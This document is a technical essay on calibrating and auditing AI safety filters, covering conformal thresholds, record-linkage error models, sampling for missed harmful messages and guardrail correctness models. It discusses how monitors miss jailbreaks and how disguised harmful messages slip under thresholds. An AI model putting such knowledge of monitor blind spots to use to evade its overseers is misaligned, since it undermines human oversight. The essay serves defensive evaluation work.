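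Safety researchers still use the Youden index. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) call the threshold that maximises the index "optimal" and compare it with a "pessimistic" one, low enough to catch every harmful example in the evaluation set. They modelled the activations of toxic text as bell-shaped clusters and calculated how much of them each threshold covered. For a filter built on BERT, a small language model, the Youden threshold covered 55% and the pessimistic one covered 100%. However, the pessimistic threshold depends on the single lowest-scoring harmful example. Even if a threshold catches all of 100 harmful examples, it could miss up to 3% of similar ones at 95% confidence.

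A generalised index, described in *Estimating the optimal threshold for a diagnostic biomarker*, multiplies specificity by a weight:

(F/H) × (1 − base rate) / base rate

For the chat service this is (20/10,000) × 9,999, or about 20. With this weight, the index gives the same answer as the cost rule without review.

### Conformal calibration

All these rules need estimates from data. If the aim is to limit the false-positive rate, conformal calibration does this with harmless examples alone:

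1. Fix the scorer so that it can't change later.
2. Score n examples that are known to be harmless and that played no part in building the scorer. These are the calibration set.
3. Score the new item and count the calibration examples that score at least as high. Call this number k.
4. Calculate the p-value, (k + 1)/(n + 1).
5. Act if the p-value is no higher than α, the chosen limit on the false-positive rate.

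Suppose there are 99 harmless examples and α is 5%. The filter acts if at most four of them score at least as high as the new item, because (4 + 1)/100 = 0.05. If the new item is harmless, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 5% chance of landing in the top five. Tied scores can only lower the chance that the filter acts.

This guarantee requires the harmless items to be exchangeable, meaning every ordering of the calibration examples and the new item is equally likely. Random draws from the same unchanging traffic meet this condition, but the guarantee can fail if the traffic changes after calibration. The scores can follow any distribution.

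A p-value of 0.01 means that only about 1% of harmless items score at least as high. It doesn't mean that the item has a 99% chance of being harmful, and when harmful items are rare, most items with that score will still be harmless. The false-positive guarantee also doesn't cover recall, because the calculation uses no harmful examples. If every harmful message scored lower than every harmless one, the filter would catch no harmful messages but still keep its false-positive rate within the limit.

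*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) shows how much recall depends on the score. The paper sets thresholds for monitors that check a language model's output as it appears. The monitors caught nearly all of one set of harmful outputs using a scorer trained for the task, but under 80% of another set using a general-purpose safety classifier. False alarms stayed within the limit in both cases. The same method can limit misses instead, using unsafe calibration examples, but then it doesn't limit false alarms, and the limit on misses holds only if future unsafe outputs resemble past ones.

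### ConformalGuard

In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) tested conformal calibration on phishing and spam filters. They used 39,935 public emails and set aside 2,000 legitimate ones for calibration. Three language models scored each email: a version of BERT trained on the task, and Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which received only a prompt asking for the probability of phishing. The target false-positive rate was 1%. For comparison, they also set an ordinary threshold on a separate validation set. The test set contained 3,911 legitimate emails and 4,080 phishing or spam emails.

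| Scorer | Distinct scores | Ordinary threshold: recall | Ordinary threshold: false-positive rate | Conformal: recall | Conformal: false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 99.6% | 0.8% | 99.5% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 93.8% | 4.0% | 87.5% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 88.7% | 1.5% | 56.4% | 0.1% |

Conformal calibration met the target for all three, but recall fell sharply for GPT-4o. The two prompted models gave only round numbers such as 0.9 and 0.95, which left many emails with the same score. A threshold could only include or exclude all the emails that shared a score. GPT-4o's threshold was the same for every target tested from 0.1% to 1%. Bista and colleagues say they would reject this scorer for a 1% limit.

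They also tried two common ways of adjusting scores, temperature scaling and isotonic regression. Neither changed any result in the table for Claude or GPT-4o, because adjusting the 11 scores can't separate emails with the same score.

Claude's ordinary threshold missed its target by too much for chance to explain. The validation set had 1,705 legitimate emails. A threshold with an underlying false-positive rate of 4% would flag about 68, whereas a 1% limit allows 17. The cutoff probably fell inside a group of tied scores, and the filter flagged the whole group. If so, raising the ordinary threshold to the next score could have met the target. Bista and colleagues point out that conformal calibration doesn't improve the ranking, and that a suitable raw threshold can produce exactly the same decisions.

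Finer scores helped more. The researchers had GPT-4o score each email three times with some randomness and averaged the results, which raised the number of distinct scores from 33 for a single such run to 105. Recall rose from 28.5% to 73.2%, with a false-positive rate of about 0.5% in both cases. Breaking ties at random raised recall to 80.0%, but 17.2% of decisions then depended on the random draw, the same drawback as in Fellegi and Sunter's randomised rule.

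Bista's group also estimated the results for BERT if 2% of emails were phishing or spam. Conformal calibration would reduce false positives from 83 to 58 per 10,000 emails (95% interval for the reduction, 10 to 43) and raise precision from 70.7% to 77.6%. If we apply the same base rate to Claude's results, false positives fall by about 314 per 10,000 emails, but the filter misses about 13 more harmful emails. That trade-off is worthwhile only if missing a harmful email is less than about 25 times as bad as a false positive.

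The recall figures may not carry over to other email. Spam made up 71% of the harmful emails, and a simple classifier identified which collection an email came from with 97.7% accuracy, so the scorers may have partly learned to recognise the collections.

Bista and colleagues also propose clearing an email if its p-value is above 0.10, sending it to an analyst if it is between 0.01 and 0.10, sending it to a specialist if it is between 0.005 and 0.01, and blocking it if it is below 0.005. With these limits, the chat service could send up to about 95,000 harmless messages a day to human reviewers and block another 5,000. A service with so little harmful traffic needs much stricter limits.

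### How many calibration examples are enough?

The conformal guarantee limits the false-positive rate on average across all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn, so the rate for the operator's own set can exceed α. With 1,000 examples and α = 1%, a new item triggers action if it scores above the tenth-highest example. By an exact binomial calculation, about 46% of calibration sets would give a threshold whose true false-positive rate is above 1%.

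Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, found the same problem with ordinary thresholds. They simulated 1,000 datasets and set each threshold so that no more than 5% of the harmless examples in the sample exceeded it. Only about half of the thresholds had an actual false-positive rate below 5%.

A stricter guarantee keeps the true rate below the limit for, say, 95% of calibration sets. Schirmer and colleagues suggest using it when a single violation would be costly and enough calibration examples are available. How many examples that takes depends on the mathematics. Chen and colleagues propose the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits the gap between a sample's distribution and the true one at every score at once. With confidence 1 − δ and m examples, the gap is at most

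√(ln(2/δ) / 2m)

For 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the bound on the gap between the measured and true false-positive rates is √(3.69/2,000) = 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points. Even if no calibration example exceeded the threshold, we could conclude only that its false-positive rate is below 4.3%, which is too loose to confirm a 1% target. Reducing the bound to half a percentage point would take about 74,000 examples.

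The binomial method of Tong and colleagues is much tighter because it considers only the threshold in question. Suppose the threshold is the highest of n harmless scores. Its true false-positive rate exceeds α only if all n examples happened to fall among the lowest-scoring 1 − α of harmless items, which has probability (1 − α)ⁿ. For α = 1%, this drops below 5% at n = 299. With more examples, a few can score above the threshold:

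| Harmless examples | Number allowed above the threshold | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.4% |
| 10,000 | 83 | 0.83% |

In each row, the actual false-positive rate is at most 1% with 95% confidence. Extra examples let the operator set a lower threshold, which brings the false-positive rate closer to the 1% limit and catches more harmful items. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) still uses this algorithm.

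A large service needs a false-positive limit far stricter than 1%. Setting the threshold takes at least about 6,000 harmless examples for a limit of 0.05% and about 300,000 for 0.001%. The operator only needs to check the highest-scoring examples, because only those affect the threshold. The check is necessary because 300,000 random messages would include about 30 harmful ones, which would push the threshold too high if they stayed in the calibration set. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) shows that wrong labels can make the binomial method too cautious in this way, and corrects for them by choosing a lower-ranked score as the threshold.

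### Two thresholds for the chat service

The chat service's 1,000,000 daily messages could be divided as follows:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the upper threshold: block | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Between the thresholds: review | 20 | 490 | 3.9% |
| Below the lower threshold: pass | 40 | 999,400 | 0.004% |

The lower threshold is the higher one from the previous section, which has 60% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.05%. Blocking every message above it would refuse 500 harmless messages a day. With the second, higher threshold, the service automatically refuses only 10 harmless messages a day and sends 510 messages to reviewers, who need 17 hours to check them at two minutes each. If the reviewers made no mistakes, which is unrealistic, the service would stop 60 harmful messages a day and miss 40.

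These thresholds don't match the costs used earlier. The cost rule blocks a message only if it has at least a 90% chance of being harmful, but the blocked messages average 80%, so some of them should go to review. Reviewing all 50 would cost 100, while the 10 wrong blocks cost 200. Blocking them might still be justified if the delay from review would let the harm happen.

The lower threshold is further off. The 40 misses cost 400,000 a day, while the reviews cost 1,020. Extending review down to the threshold with 90% recall would cost about 19,000 more and prevent 30 misses worth 300,000, but it would take another 318 hours of work a day. If the operator didn't have the staff, blocking those messages outright would still be cheaper than letting them through, since refusing about 9,500 harmless ones would cost only 190,000. An operator who finds that unacceptable must value a miss at fewer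 than about 317 false blocks, not 500. The lower threshold in the table therefore makes sense only if workload is limited or the stated costs are wrong.

### Separate thresholds for different harms

Using a single value of H assumes that all harmful messages are equally bad. Tepping faced a similar problem in linking records, since a wrong link could do more damage for some records than for others. He recommended dividing the record pairs into classes and solving the problem separately for each class. A filter can also distinguish between kinds of harm if it estimates a probability for each. The expected loss from passing a message is then the sum of each probability multiplied by the loss from that kind of harm.

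Suppose missing an insult costs 200 and missing a message that helps with a biological weapon costs 1,000,000. A message with a 0.5% chance of being an insult has an expected cost of 1, which is less than the cost of a review, so the operator should pass it. A message with a 0.0005% chance of helping with a weapon has an expected cost of 5, so the operator should send it to review. A single threshold on a general harm score would probably get at least one of these messages wrong.

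False positives also add up across separate filters. Ten filters that each flag 0.1% of harmless messages could together flag up to 1%. To keep the total at 0.1%, the operator could allow each filter 0.01%. At 95% confidence per filter, the chance that at least one exceeds its limit could still be as high as 50%. Raising the confidence to 99.5% per filter reduces that chance to at most 5%, but it takes about 53,000 harmless examples, which all ten filters can share. Harmful examples are harder to share because the operator has to measure recall for each harm, and the most serious harms usually have the fewest known cases.

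## How can error rates be estimated when most true answers are unknown?

The thresholds chosen for the chat service let 40 harmful messages through each day, but a real operator wouldn't know that number. Staff can check the 50 blocked messages and the 510 in the review zone to see how many were flagged correctly, but nobody reads the other 999,440. The operator can therefore measure the filter's precision but not its recall.

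Record linkage has the same problem. Clerks can check a sample of links, but the missed matches are scattered among millions of rejected pairs. Dasylva, Goussanou and Nambeu (2024), in *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews*, compare the two usual ways to estimate the errors. Clerks can inspect a random sample of pairs, which works for any linkage procedure but is expensive. Statisticians can instead fit a model of the errors, which costs less but depends on assumptions about how the linkage works. Armstrong and Mayda (1993), in *Model-based estimation of record linkage error rates*, wrote that models were easier but manual samples were the usual practice. Dasylva and Goussanou (2025), in *Evaluating the Accuracy when Linking Records in Waves*, report that Statistics Canada still measures linkage errors by clerical review, although cost pressures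 are increasing its interest in models.

### Fitting two curves to the match weights

Belin and Rubin (1995), in *A Method for Calibrating False-Match Rates in Record Linkage*, estimate the false match rate from the match weights themselves. A histogram of weights mixes true matches, which mostly have high weights, with false ones, which mostly have lower weights. If a statistician can separate the histogram into two curves, the share of false matches above any cutoff follows by arithmetic. The method works like this:

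1. Take some pairs whose true status is known. Transform their weights so that each group's distribution is close to a bell curve. The Box-Cox transformation does this by raising every weight to a suitable power, or taking its logarithm, which keeps the weights in the same order.
2. Calculate from these labelled pairs how much more one group's transformed weights vary than the other's, and keep that ratio fixed.
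3. Use the EM algorithm, which linkage software also uses to estimate m and u, to fit two bell curves to the weights of all the pairs and to estimate the share of false matches.
4. For each cutoff, calculate how much of each curve lies above it.

If q is the share of false matches among all the pairs, the estimated false match rate at a cutoff is

q × (share of false matches above it) / [q × (share of false matches above it) + (1 − q) × (share of true matches above it)]

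Suppose 10% of the pairs are false matches, and the cutoff admits 2% of the false matches and 95% of the true ones. The false match rate among the admitted pairs is then 0.002 / (0.002 + 0.855), or 0.23%.

The method performed well on census data. Belin and Rubin also simulated many situations that violated its assumptions, and found that on average it slightly overstated the false match rate. Users would usually prefer that to an understatement.

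### The Census Bureau's test

Layne, Wagner and Rothhaas (2014) later tested the method on far more data at the US Census Bureau, in *Estimating Record Linkage False Match Rate for the Person Identification Validation*. They studied a system that gives each person in a file an anonymous identifier by matching the file against Social Security records. They selected records whose Social Security number, name and birth date all agreed with those records, so they knew who each person was. They then removed the Social Security numbers, ran the records through the usual matching software, and counted a link as false if the software assigned a different identifier. This gave them labels for hundreds of millions of records without any clerical work. For example, the name search linked 49.4 million Medicare records, of which 129,480 (0.26%) were linked incorrectly.

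They compared these observed rates with the rates from their version of the Belin–Rubin model:

| Data | Search | Modelled false match rate | Observed false match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare | Address (strictest rounds) | 2.22% | 0.004% |
| Medicare | Name | 2.23% | 0.26% |
| Medicare | Birth date | 4.05% | 0.18% |
| Indian Health Service | Name | 0.27% | 0.71% |
| Indian Health Service | Birth date | 0.11% | 0.39% |
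| Commercial | Address (strictest rounds) | 1.70% | 0.15% |
| Commercial | Name | 2.55% | 4.18% |
| Commercial | Birth date | 1.67% | 6.60% |

The model's estimate was too high in five of the comparisons and too low in six, including those that searched neighbouring postal areas. In one more, the calculation did not converge. Errors in both directions are worse than a consistent bias because users can't correct for them. Someone relying on the model would have thought the birth-date search was more accurate on the commercial data than on Medicare, when its error rate was actually 37 times as high on the commercial data.

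Layne and colleagues attribute the failure to the shape of the distributions. Most records were complete and agreed on nearly everything, so they received the same weight and formed one tall spike. The weights of the true matches had two peaks, and the transformation only moved them. The weights of the false matches were skewed before and after it. GPT-4o's phishing scores would cause the same problem because they took only ten values, and a smooth curve can't fit a few separate spikes.

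The observed rates don't describe the system's normal operation either. Records with a verified number would normally skip these searches, and the name and birth-date searches would receive only records that earlier searches had failed to match. The file used for the commercial birth-date search was also missing half its birth dates. But the model and the count used the same links, so these peculiarities don't explain the model's error.

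*A case study of recorded linkage* notes that existing ways of estimating linkage errors can give different results, and proposes simulation instead. Its program, SimRate, generates a large set of artificial pairs that agree and disagree as often as real matched and unmatched pairs do, then estimates the error rates from the artificial pairs' weights. Setting those frequencies still requires some real pairs already known to be matched or unmatched.

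### Labels from the two extremes

Winkler (2007), in *Automatically Estimating Record Linkage False Match Rates*, tried to estimate error rates without any pairs already known to be matches or non-matches. The method treats pairs with very high weights as matches and pairs with very low weights as non-matches, then runs the EM algorithm on all the pairs, using these "pseudo-true" labels as a partial guide.

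Winkler tested it on three pairs of files from the 1990 census, for which clerks and field workers had established the truth:

| | Files A | Files B | Files C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs labelled as matches (share wrong) | 8,817 (0.8%) | 2,674 (1.0%) | 2,492 (1.0%) |
| Pairs labelled as non-matches (share wrong) | 98,257 (0.1%) | 27,744 (0.04%) | 31,266 (0.2%) |
| Pairs left unlabelled (share that are matches) | 9,231 (13.6%) | 8,377 (13.8%) | 3,569 (36.9%) |

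The artificial labels were nearly all correct. The method used them to estimate where the score distributions of matches and non-matches overlap, which covers the lowest-scoring 30% of matches and the highest-scoring 5% of non-matches. These pairs cause the errors near a threshold. The estimates were reasonably accurate except for false matches in files C, and Winkler could not explain that exception. Files C stand out in the table because more than a third of their unlabelled pairs were matches, but a user without the true labels could not have known this.

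In earlier work, Winkler used between 516 and 588 pairs with true labels from each set of files, all chosen from the uncertain cases near the thresholds. This gave slightly better estimates, especially in the tails of the distributions. These few hundred labels were more useful than 100,000 labels on easy pairs. Winkler thought even this much labelling was usually impractical for a census, because every region needs its own sample and the matching has to finish within days.

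Missed matches are much harder to estimate. Winkler gives the example of a woman listed as Susan K. Jones, born on January 16, 1964, in one file and as Karen Smith, born on November 10, 1975, in the other. She has changed her surname and uses her middle name, and the second birth date is wrong. Nothing in the two records would lead software or a clerk to compare them. Winkler concludes that it is nearly impossible to tell how many matches the software has missed if a file contains many such cases. The 1990 files were an exception because field workers had found almost all of the matches.

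### When the data can't determine the error rates

Collecting more data doesn't always help. Suppose the chat service flags 560 messages a day and nobody has checked any of them. There could be 100 harmful messages, of which the filter flags 60, along with 500 false alarms. Or there could be 1,000 harmful messages, of which it flags 500, along with 60 false alarms. Another year of traffic would give a more precise estimate of the flag rate, but it wouldn't help tell which explanation is right. Statisticians call a model identifiable if only one set of values for its unknowns could produce the data.

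Linkage models can lose this property when they stop assuming that fields are independent. The earlier model with three independent fields had seven unknowns and seven equations. Allowing surname and address agreement to be correlated among non-matches adds an eighth unknown but no new equation. Dasylva and colleagues warned in 2019 that some of these models have too many unknowns however large the sample is. They added that having enough equations doesn't prove that the solution is unique.

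Their alternative is to count how many links each record receives. Suppose each record in a survey has exactly one partner in a complete register. If a survey record has no links, the software has certainly missed its match. If it has three links, at least two of them are false. Let p be the probability that the software links a record to its true partner, and f the average number of false links per record. If false links follow a Poisson distribution, the standard one for counts of rare events, then

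share of records with no links = (1 − p) × e^(−f)

average number of links = p + f

Suppose 8.2% of records have no links and the average is 1.1 links per record. Let p be the probability that a record is linked to its true match, and f the average number of false links per record. The only solution is p = 0.9 and f = 0.2, so recall is 90% and precision is 0.9/1.1, or 82%. This estimate doesn't require anyone to inspect pairs, and it allows the fields to depend on one another in any way. The full model also lets p and f vary between groups of records, since people with common surnames get more false links. Dasylva and colleagues prove that this model is still identifiable.

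This works because every record is known to have one partner. *A New Model for the Automated Identification of Duplicate Records* (Dasylva and Goussanou, 2022) adapts the idea to finding duplicates within one file, where most records have no partner. The link counts then give the precision and the share of records with a detected duplicate, but the user must already know how many duplicates exist to calculate recall. The estimates are also less reliable when duplicates are rare. In simulations, the estimated share of detected duplicates among people with the most common surnames was about 1% too high when 10% of people had a duplicate record, and 28% too high when only 2% did.

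The count model also requires the software to decide about each pair without regard to other records. Many agencies break this rule by linking in waves, first with a strict method and then with a looser one applied only to the records still unlinked. In the 2025 simulations by Dasylva and Goussanou, the simple model overstated both precision and recall under these conditions, by 8% for a population of 100,000 and by 14% for 200,000. A version that modelled the waves understated them by about 2% and 4%. Many safety systems similarly run a scan that uses little compute, followed by a closer check, so an error model for one stage may not describe the whole system.

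### What carries over to safety scores

Link counts are of little use for estimating a safety filter's error rates, because a message has no fixed number of true matches. Both harmful and harmless messages may resemble no stored examples or hundreds.

Fitting two curves is possible, but a low base rate makes the estimates very sensitive to small errors in the fit. Suppose harmless scores average 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the threshold is 0.73. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 480 harmless messages a day exceed the threshold. If the upper end of the distribution is slightly wider, as if the standard deviation were 0.103, about 680 do. An analyst who assumed the narrower curve would count the extra 200 as harmful, which is twice the number of harmful messages in the whole day's traffic.

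Labels from the extremes fail for a different reason, which is that harmful messages are so rare that a few wrong labels can hide a large share of them. If the operator labelled all 999,440 passed messages as harmless, only 0.004% of the labels would be wrong, a lower error rate than in any of Winkler's files, but 40% of the harmful messages would be missed. In Winkler's files A, the pairs wrongly labelled as non-matches were only about 1% of all matches. High scores are also unreliable as labels if they often come from quotation, as they did in Xiao's test of DonkeyRail.

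Two other record-linkage practices transfer better to filters. Winkler's finding suggests that an operator should first label a few hundred messages near the threshold, at least to estimate error rates there. The second practice is to add cases with known answers. To estimate false links, Robach and colleagues add synthetic records that can't truly match anyone and count how many the software links. A filter's operator can estimate misses by sending harmful test messages through the live system and counting how many it fails to flag.

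### Reading passed messages at random

The most direct way to find missed messages is to read a random sample of what the filter passed. Each such message has a 40 in 999,440 chance of being harmful. The probability that a sample of n messages contains no harmful ones is approximately

(1 − 40/999,440)ⁿ

The operator would have to read about 75,000 messages to have a 95% chance of seeing even one miss. At two minutes per message, that would take 2,500 hours.

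Such a sample would contain three harmful messages on average. If reviewers found exactly three, the best estimate would be 40 misses a day, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 117. Since the filter catches 60 harmful messages a day, its recall could be anywhere from 34% to 88%. Estimating recall precisely therefore takes a larger sample than detecting that the filter misses harmful messages.

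### Sampling by score

Reviewers will find more misses if they concentrate on messages that scored just below the threshold. In stratified sampling, the operator divides the messages into score bands, samples each band at its own rate, and scales up each band's results separately. In importance sampling, each message has its own probability of selection, which usually rises with its score. Both methods correct for uneven sampling by counting a harmful message that had a probability π of being selected as 1/π messages.

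For example, suppose reviewers read half of the messages that score around 0.6, 5% of those around 0.4, and 0.1% of those around 0.2. Each harmful message they find in these groups counts as 2, 20 or 1,000 harmful messages, respectively. If they find eight in the first group, one in the second and none in the third, the estimated total is 8 × 2 + 1 × 20 = 36 harmful messages.

The chat service's passed messages fall into two bands. The 9,529 that score above the lower threshold from the base-rate example include 30 harmful ones, and the 989,911 below it include 10. Here are three ways to spend 5,000 reviews:

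| Plan | Reviews in upper band | Reviews in lower band | Harmful messages found, on average | Standard error of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 48 | 4,952 | 0.2 | 89 |
| Mostly upper band | 3,000 | 2,000 | 9.5 | 71 |
| Smallest standard error | 726 | 4,274 | 2.3 | 52 |

The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true total of 40. It is smallest when the probability of selecting a message is proportional to the square root of its chance of being harmful, so a message that is 100 times as likely to be harmful should be ten times as likely to be read. Concentrating on the upper band is the best way to collect examples of misses, which are useful for improving the filter, but it isn't the best way to count them. Even the best plan for counting them has a standard error larger than the number it is meant to estimate.

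The low-scoring messages cause nearly all of this uncertainty. Under the second plan, reviewers would probably find nine or ten harmful messages in the upper band, each counting as 3.2, and none in the lower band. The estimate would be about 30, and it would look precise because it rests on several cases. But finding no harmful messages in a sample of 2,000 from the lower band is compatible with almost 1,500 in the whole band. In about one sample in 50, reviewers would find one, and the estimate would rise by 495. If the operator never sampled the lower band, the estimate would leave out its harmful messages, no matter how many other messages were reviewed.

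Sampling by score therefore works well when misses lie just under the threshold and badly when attackers have disguised their messages enough to score low. The operator needs another way to find these messages, such as user reports, account history or a different kind of detector.

A second source also allows a capture–recapture estimate, which statisticians use to find out how many people a census missed. The method compares two lists of the same population:

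estimated total = (number on list A × number on list B) / number on both lists

Suppose the filter catches 60 harmful messages in a day, and users report 20 harmful messages, 12 of which the filter had caught. The estimated total is 60 × 20 / 12 = 100, and the filter's estimated recall is 12/20, or 60%.

The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make a message more or less likely to be on the other. If obvious messages tend to attract both flags and reports, the overlap might be 18 instead of 12, which would lower the estimated total to 67 and raise the estimated recall to 90%. Statisticians have proposed a similar technique for counting the matches lost through blocking, but Dasylva and colleagues point out that it needs two independent blocking criteria, which usually don't exist.

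### Known harmful examples and the rule of three

An operator can avoid searching for rare messages by testing the filter on examples already known to be harmful. If the true miss rate is r, the chance that the filter catches all of n independent examples is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the rule of three. If the filter misses none of the n examples, the miss rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This upper limit is about 1% after no misses in 300 tests and about 1.6% after one miss.

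The examples have to be independent. If the 300 consist of ten jailbreaks with 30 rewordings each, and the filter always treats rewordings of the same jailbreak alike, there are only ten independent tests and the limit is 26%.

The result also applies only to harmful messages like those in the test. Suppose the 300 examples represent the methods behind 90% of real harmful messages, and the other 10% use a disguise that nobody has collected. The filter could miss 1% of the familiar messages and all of the disguised ones, for an overall miss rate of about 11%. The gap between the miss rate in testing and in real use can be even wider. Galinkin and Sablotny's classifier missed most of the jailbreaks in an unfamiliar collection.

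Examples from the service's own logs are especially misleading. Most of the harmful messages an operator knows about are ones the filter flagged. If the operator tests the same filter on them, it will catch them all again, and the rule of three will make the miss rate look tiny. Examples from user reports, outside testers or investigations of actual harm are better because people can find them even if the filter missed them.

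### Imperfect labels

These calculations assume that the labeller, whether a person or a language model, is always right. If the labeller marks 1% of harmless messages as harmful, the random sample of 75,000 passed messages will include about 750 harmless messages labelled harmful, along with about three that really are harmful. Scaling up all 753 would give an estimate of about 10,000 misses a day instead of 40, and the filter's recall would appear to be 0.6%.

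If the operator knows the labeller's error rates, there is a standard correction:

true share harmful = (share marked harmful − labeller's false-positive rate) / (labeller's recall − labeller's false-positive rate)

The correction works when harmful messages are fairly common. Here it would subtract 750 from 753, which would require knowing the false-positive rate impossibly exactly. If the true rate were 0.99% instead of 1%, the estimate would be off by 7.5 messages, more than the three harmful ones it is meant to count. Chance alone would also make the number of false positives vary by about 27 from one sample to the next.

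Checking the marked messages again is more effective. Reading 753 messages takes 25 hours, compared with the 2,500 hours already spent. If a second labeller had the same error rate but made independent mistakes, about seven or eight false positives would remain, and a third labeller would leave almost none. But the labellers may make the same mistakes, because a nurse's question about fatal doses could mislead all three.

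Repeated checks don't recover harmful messages that the first labeller marked as harmless. Random oversights have a small effect, since a labeller who misses one harmful message in five lowers the estimate from 40 to 32. The error can be much larger if the labeller shares the filter's weaknesses. A language model that judges messages by the same surface features as the filter may mark all 40 disguised messages as harmless, which would make the filter's measured recall 100%.

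Wrong labels also affect tests on examples labeled harmful. If six of the 300 examples are actually harmless and the filter correctly passes them, the tester will record a 2% miss rate even though the filter caught every harmful example.

Even carefully built reference data contain such errors. In Winkler's census files, 1% to 2% of the codes showing which pairs matched were thought to be wrong and had to be corrected before the study. The Census Bureau's labels from Social Security numbers are probably much more accurate, but they need to be, because they are used to measure very low error rates. The strictest address searches on Medicare records had an observed error rate of 0.004%. If one label in 10,000 had wrongly counted a correct link as false, the rate would have appeared to be 0.014%, more than three times as high.

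### Predicting whether a guardrail is right

Some operators can't label a sample because privacy rules or contracts forbid staff from reading users' messages. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested whether a separate model could judge a guardrail's decisions instead. This "correctness model" is trained on public datasets with known answers. It takes a message and the guardrail's decision, and predicts whether the decision is right.

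They used 13 datasets of jailbreaks, prompt injections, other attacks and ordinary requests. To imitate unfamiliar traffic, they held out each dataset in turn, trained or instructed the correctness model with the other 12, and tested it on the one left out. Some of the correctness models were GPT-5.4 with ten labelled examples in its prompt. Others were smaller language models trained for the task. The table gives the best result of each kind, averaged over the 13 datasets:

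| Guardrail | Guardrail's accuracy | GPT-5.4's accuracy in judging its decisions | Trained model's accuracy in judging its decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 2B | 58% | 84% | 73% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 79% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 69% | 83% | 76% |

The right baseline is the guardrail's own accuracy, because a model that always answered "correct" would match it. GPT-5.4 beat this baseline by 11 to 26 percentage points, but the gains varied greatly between datasets. With Qwen3Guard, for instance, two of the three ways of prompting GPT-5.4 helped on only six of the 13 datasets. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smaller models, did worse than the baseline for two of the guardrails.

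To estimate an error rate, an operator needs probabilities that are accurate on average. If a model gives 1,000 decisions a 90% chance of being correct, about 900 should be correct. On unfamiliar datasets, even the best correctness model's probabilities differed from the actual accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average. (This test covered only the smaller models, because GPT-5.4's interface didn't provide probabilities.) Faulkner and colleagues therefore advise against using the scores to estimate a guardrail's overall accuracy. The chat service's filter makes 540 mistakes in a million decisions, so a 20-point error would make the estimate meaningless.

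The scores were more useful for ranking decisions. The three guardrails got between 33% and 44% of their decisions wrong. The best rankings could pick out a group containing 24% to 36% of the decisions, of which at most 10% were wrong, though the cutoffs came from the test results and might do worse on new data. The rankings were much less useful under a stricter privacy rule, where the correctness model saw only a scrambled code for each message. For two of the guardrails, it could then pick out fewer than 2% of decisions at the same 10% error rate.

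Faulkner and colleagues suggest accepting the highest-ranked decisions and sending the rest to a stronger automated check. When the harm is rare, many correct decisions would go to that check even if the ranking were good. If the correctness model ranked only 5% of the chat service's correct decisions too low to accept, the stronger check would receive about 50,000 correct decisions a day, along with at most 540 mistakes.

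An operator whose staff may read only a limited number of messages could also use the ranking to choose the sample. The correctness scores would set each message's probability of selection, and each harmful message reviewers found would count as one divided by that probability. Because the operator knows these probabilities exactly, the estimated number of harmful messages would be right on average as long as every message had some chance of selection. This would hold even if the scores were badly calibrated, though poor scores would make the estimate less precise.

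## Does a threshold still hold when traffic, reference sets or models change?

An error rate is measured on the messages and software of a particular period, and both can change. A news story can prompt thousands of harmless questions about a poison, attackers can find a new way to disguise their messages, and a supplier can replace the embedding model that produces the scores.

### Four kinds of change

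The chat service's lower threshold has 60% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.05%. Here is what could happen to its daily results if the operator left that threshold alone:

| Change | Recall | False-positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Misses | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.05% | 60 | 500 | 40 | 10.7% |
| Harmful messages become ten times as common | 60% | 0.05% | 600 | 500 | 400 | 54.5% |
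| Harmless messages start to look more dangerous | 60% | 0.10% | 60 | 1,000 | 40 | 5.7% |
| Attackers adopt a disguise | 30% | 0.05% | 30 | 500 | 70 | 5.7% |
| A new scorer gives higher scores to everything | 80% | 0.50% | 80 | 5,000 | 20 | 1.6% |

A change in the base rate alone doesn't affect recall or the false-positive rate, because recall is measured only on harmful messages and the false-positive rate only on harmless ones. The operator may still want to move the threshold, since the threshold with the lowest expected loss depends on the base rate. A change in the kinds of harmless messages affects only the false-positive rate, and a change in the kinds of harmful messages affects only recall. A new scorer or reference set can affect both.

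Reviewers would see precision fall to 5.7% whether harmless traffic had changed or attackers had adopted a disguise. Raising the threshold would be reasonable if changed traffic were causing extra false alarms, but if attackers were disguising their messages, it would make the filter miss even more of them.

### Misplaced thresholds and failed rankings

If a new scorer adds 0.1 to every score, the operator can add 0.1 to the threshold and get the same decisions as before, because the scorer still ranks messages correctly. But if harmful messages no longer score higher than harmless ones, moving the threshold only trades missed harmful messages for false alarms, or the reverse.

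Zhang, Qiu and colleagues found both problems in one experiment (*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, 2026). They studied requests whose safety can depend on a picture. For example, asking how to serve a dish is harmless if the picture shows fresh food but dangerous if it shows spoiled food. They trained probes on the activations of two vision-language models, using one of two public test collections, VSCBench or MSSBench. They set each threshold for a 5% false-positive rate, then applied the probe and threshold to the other collection.

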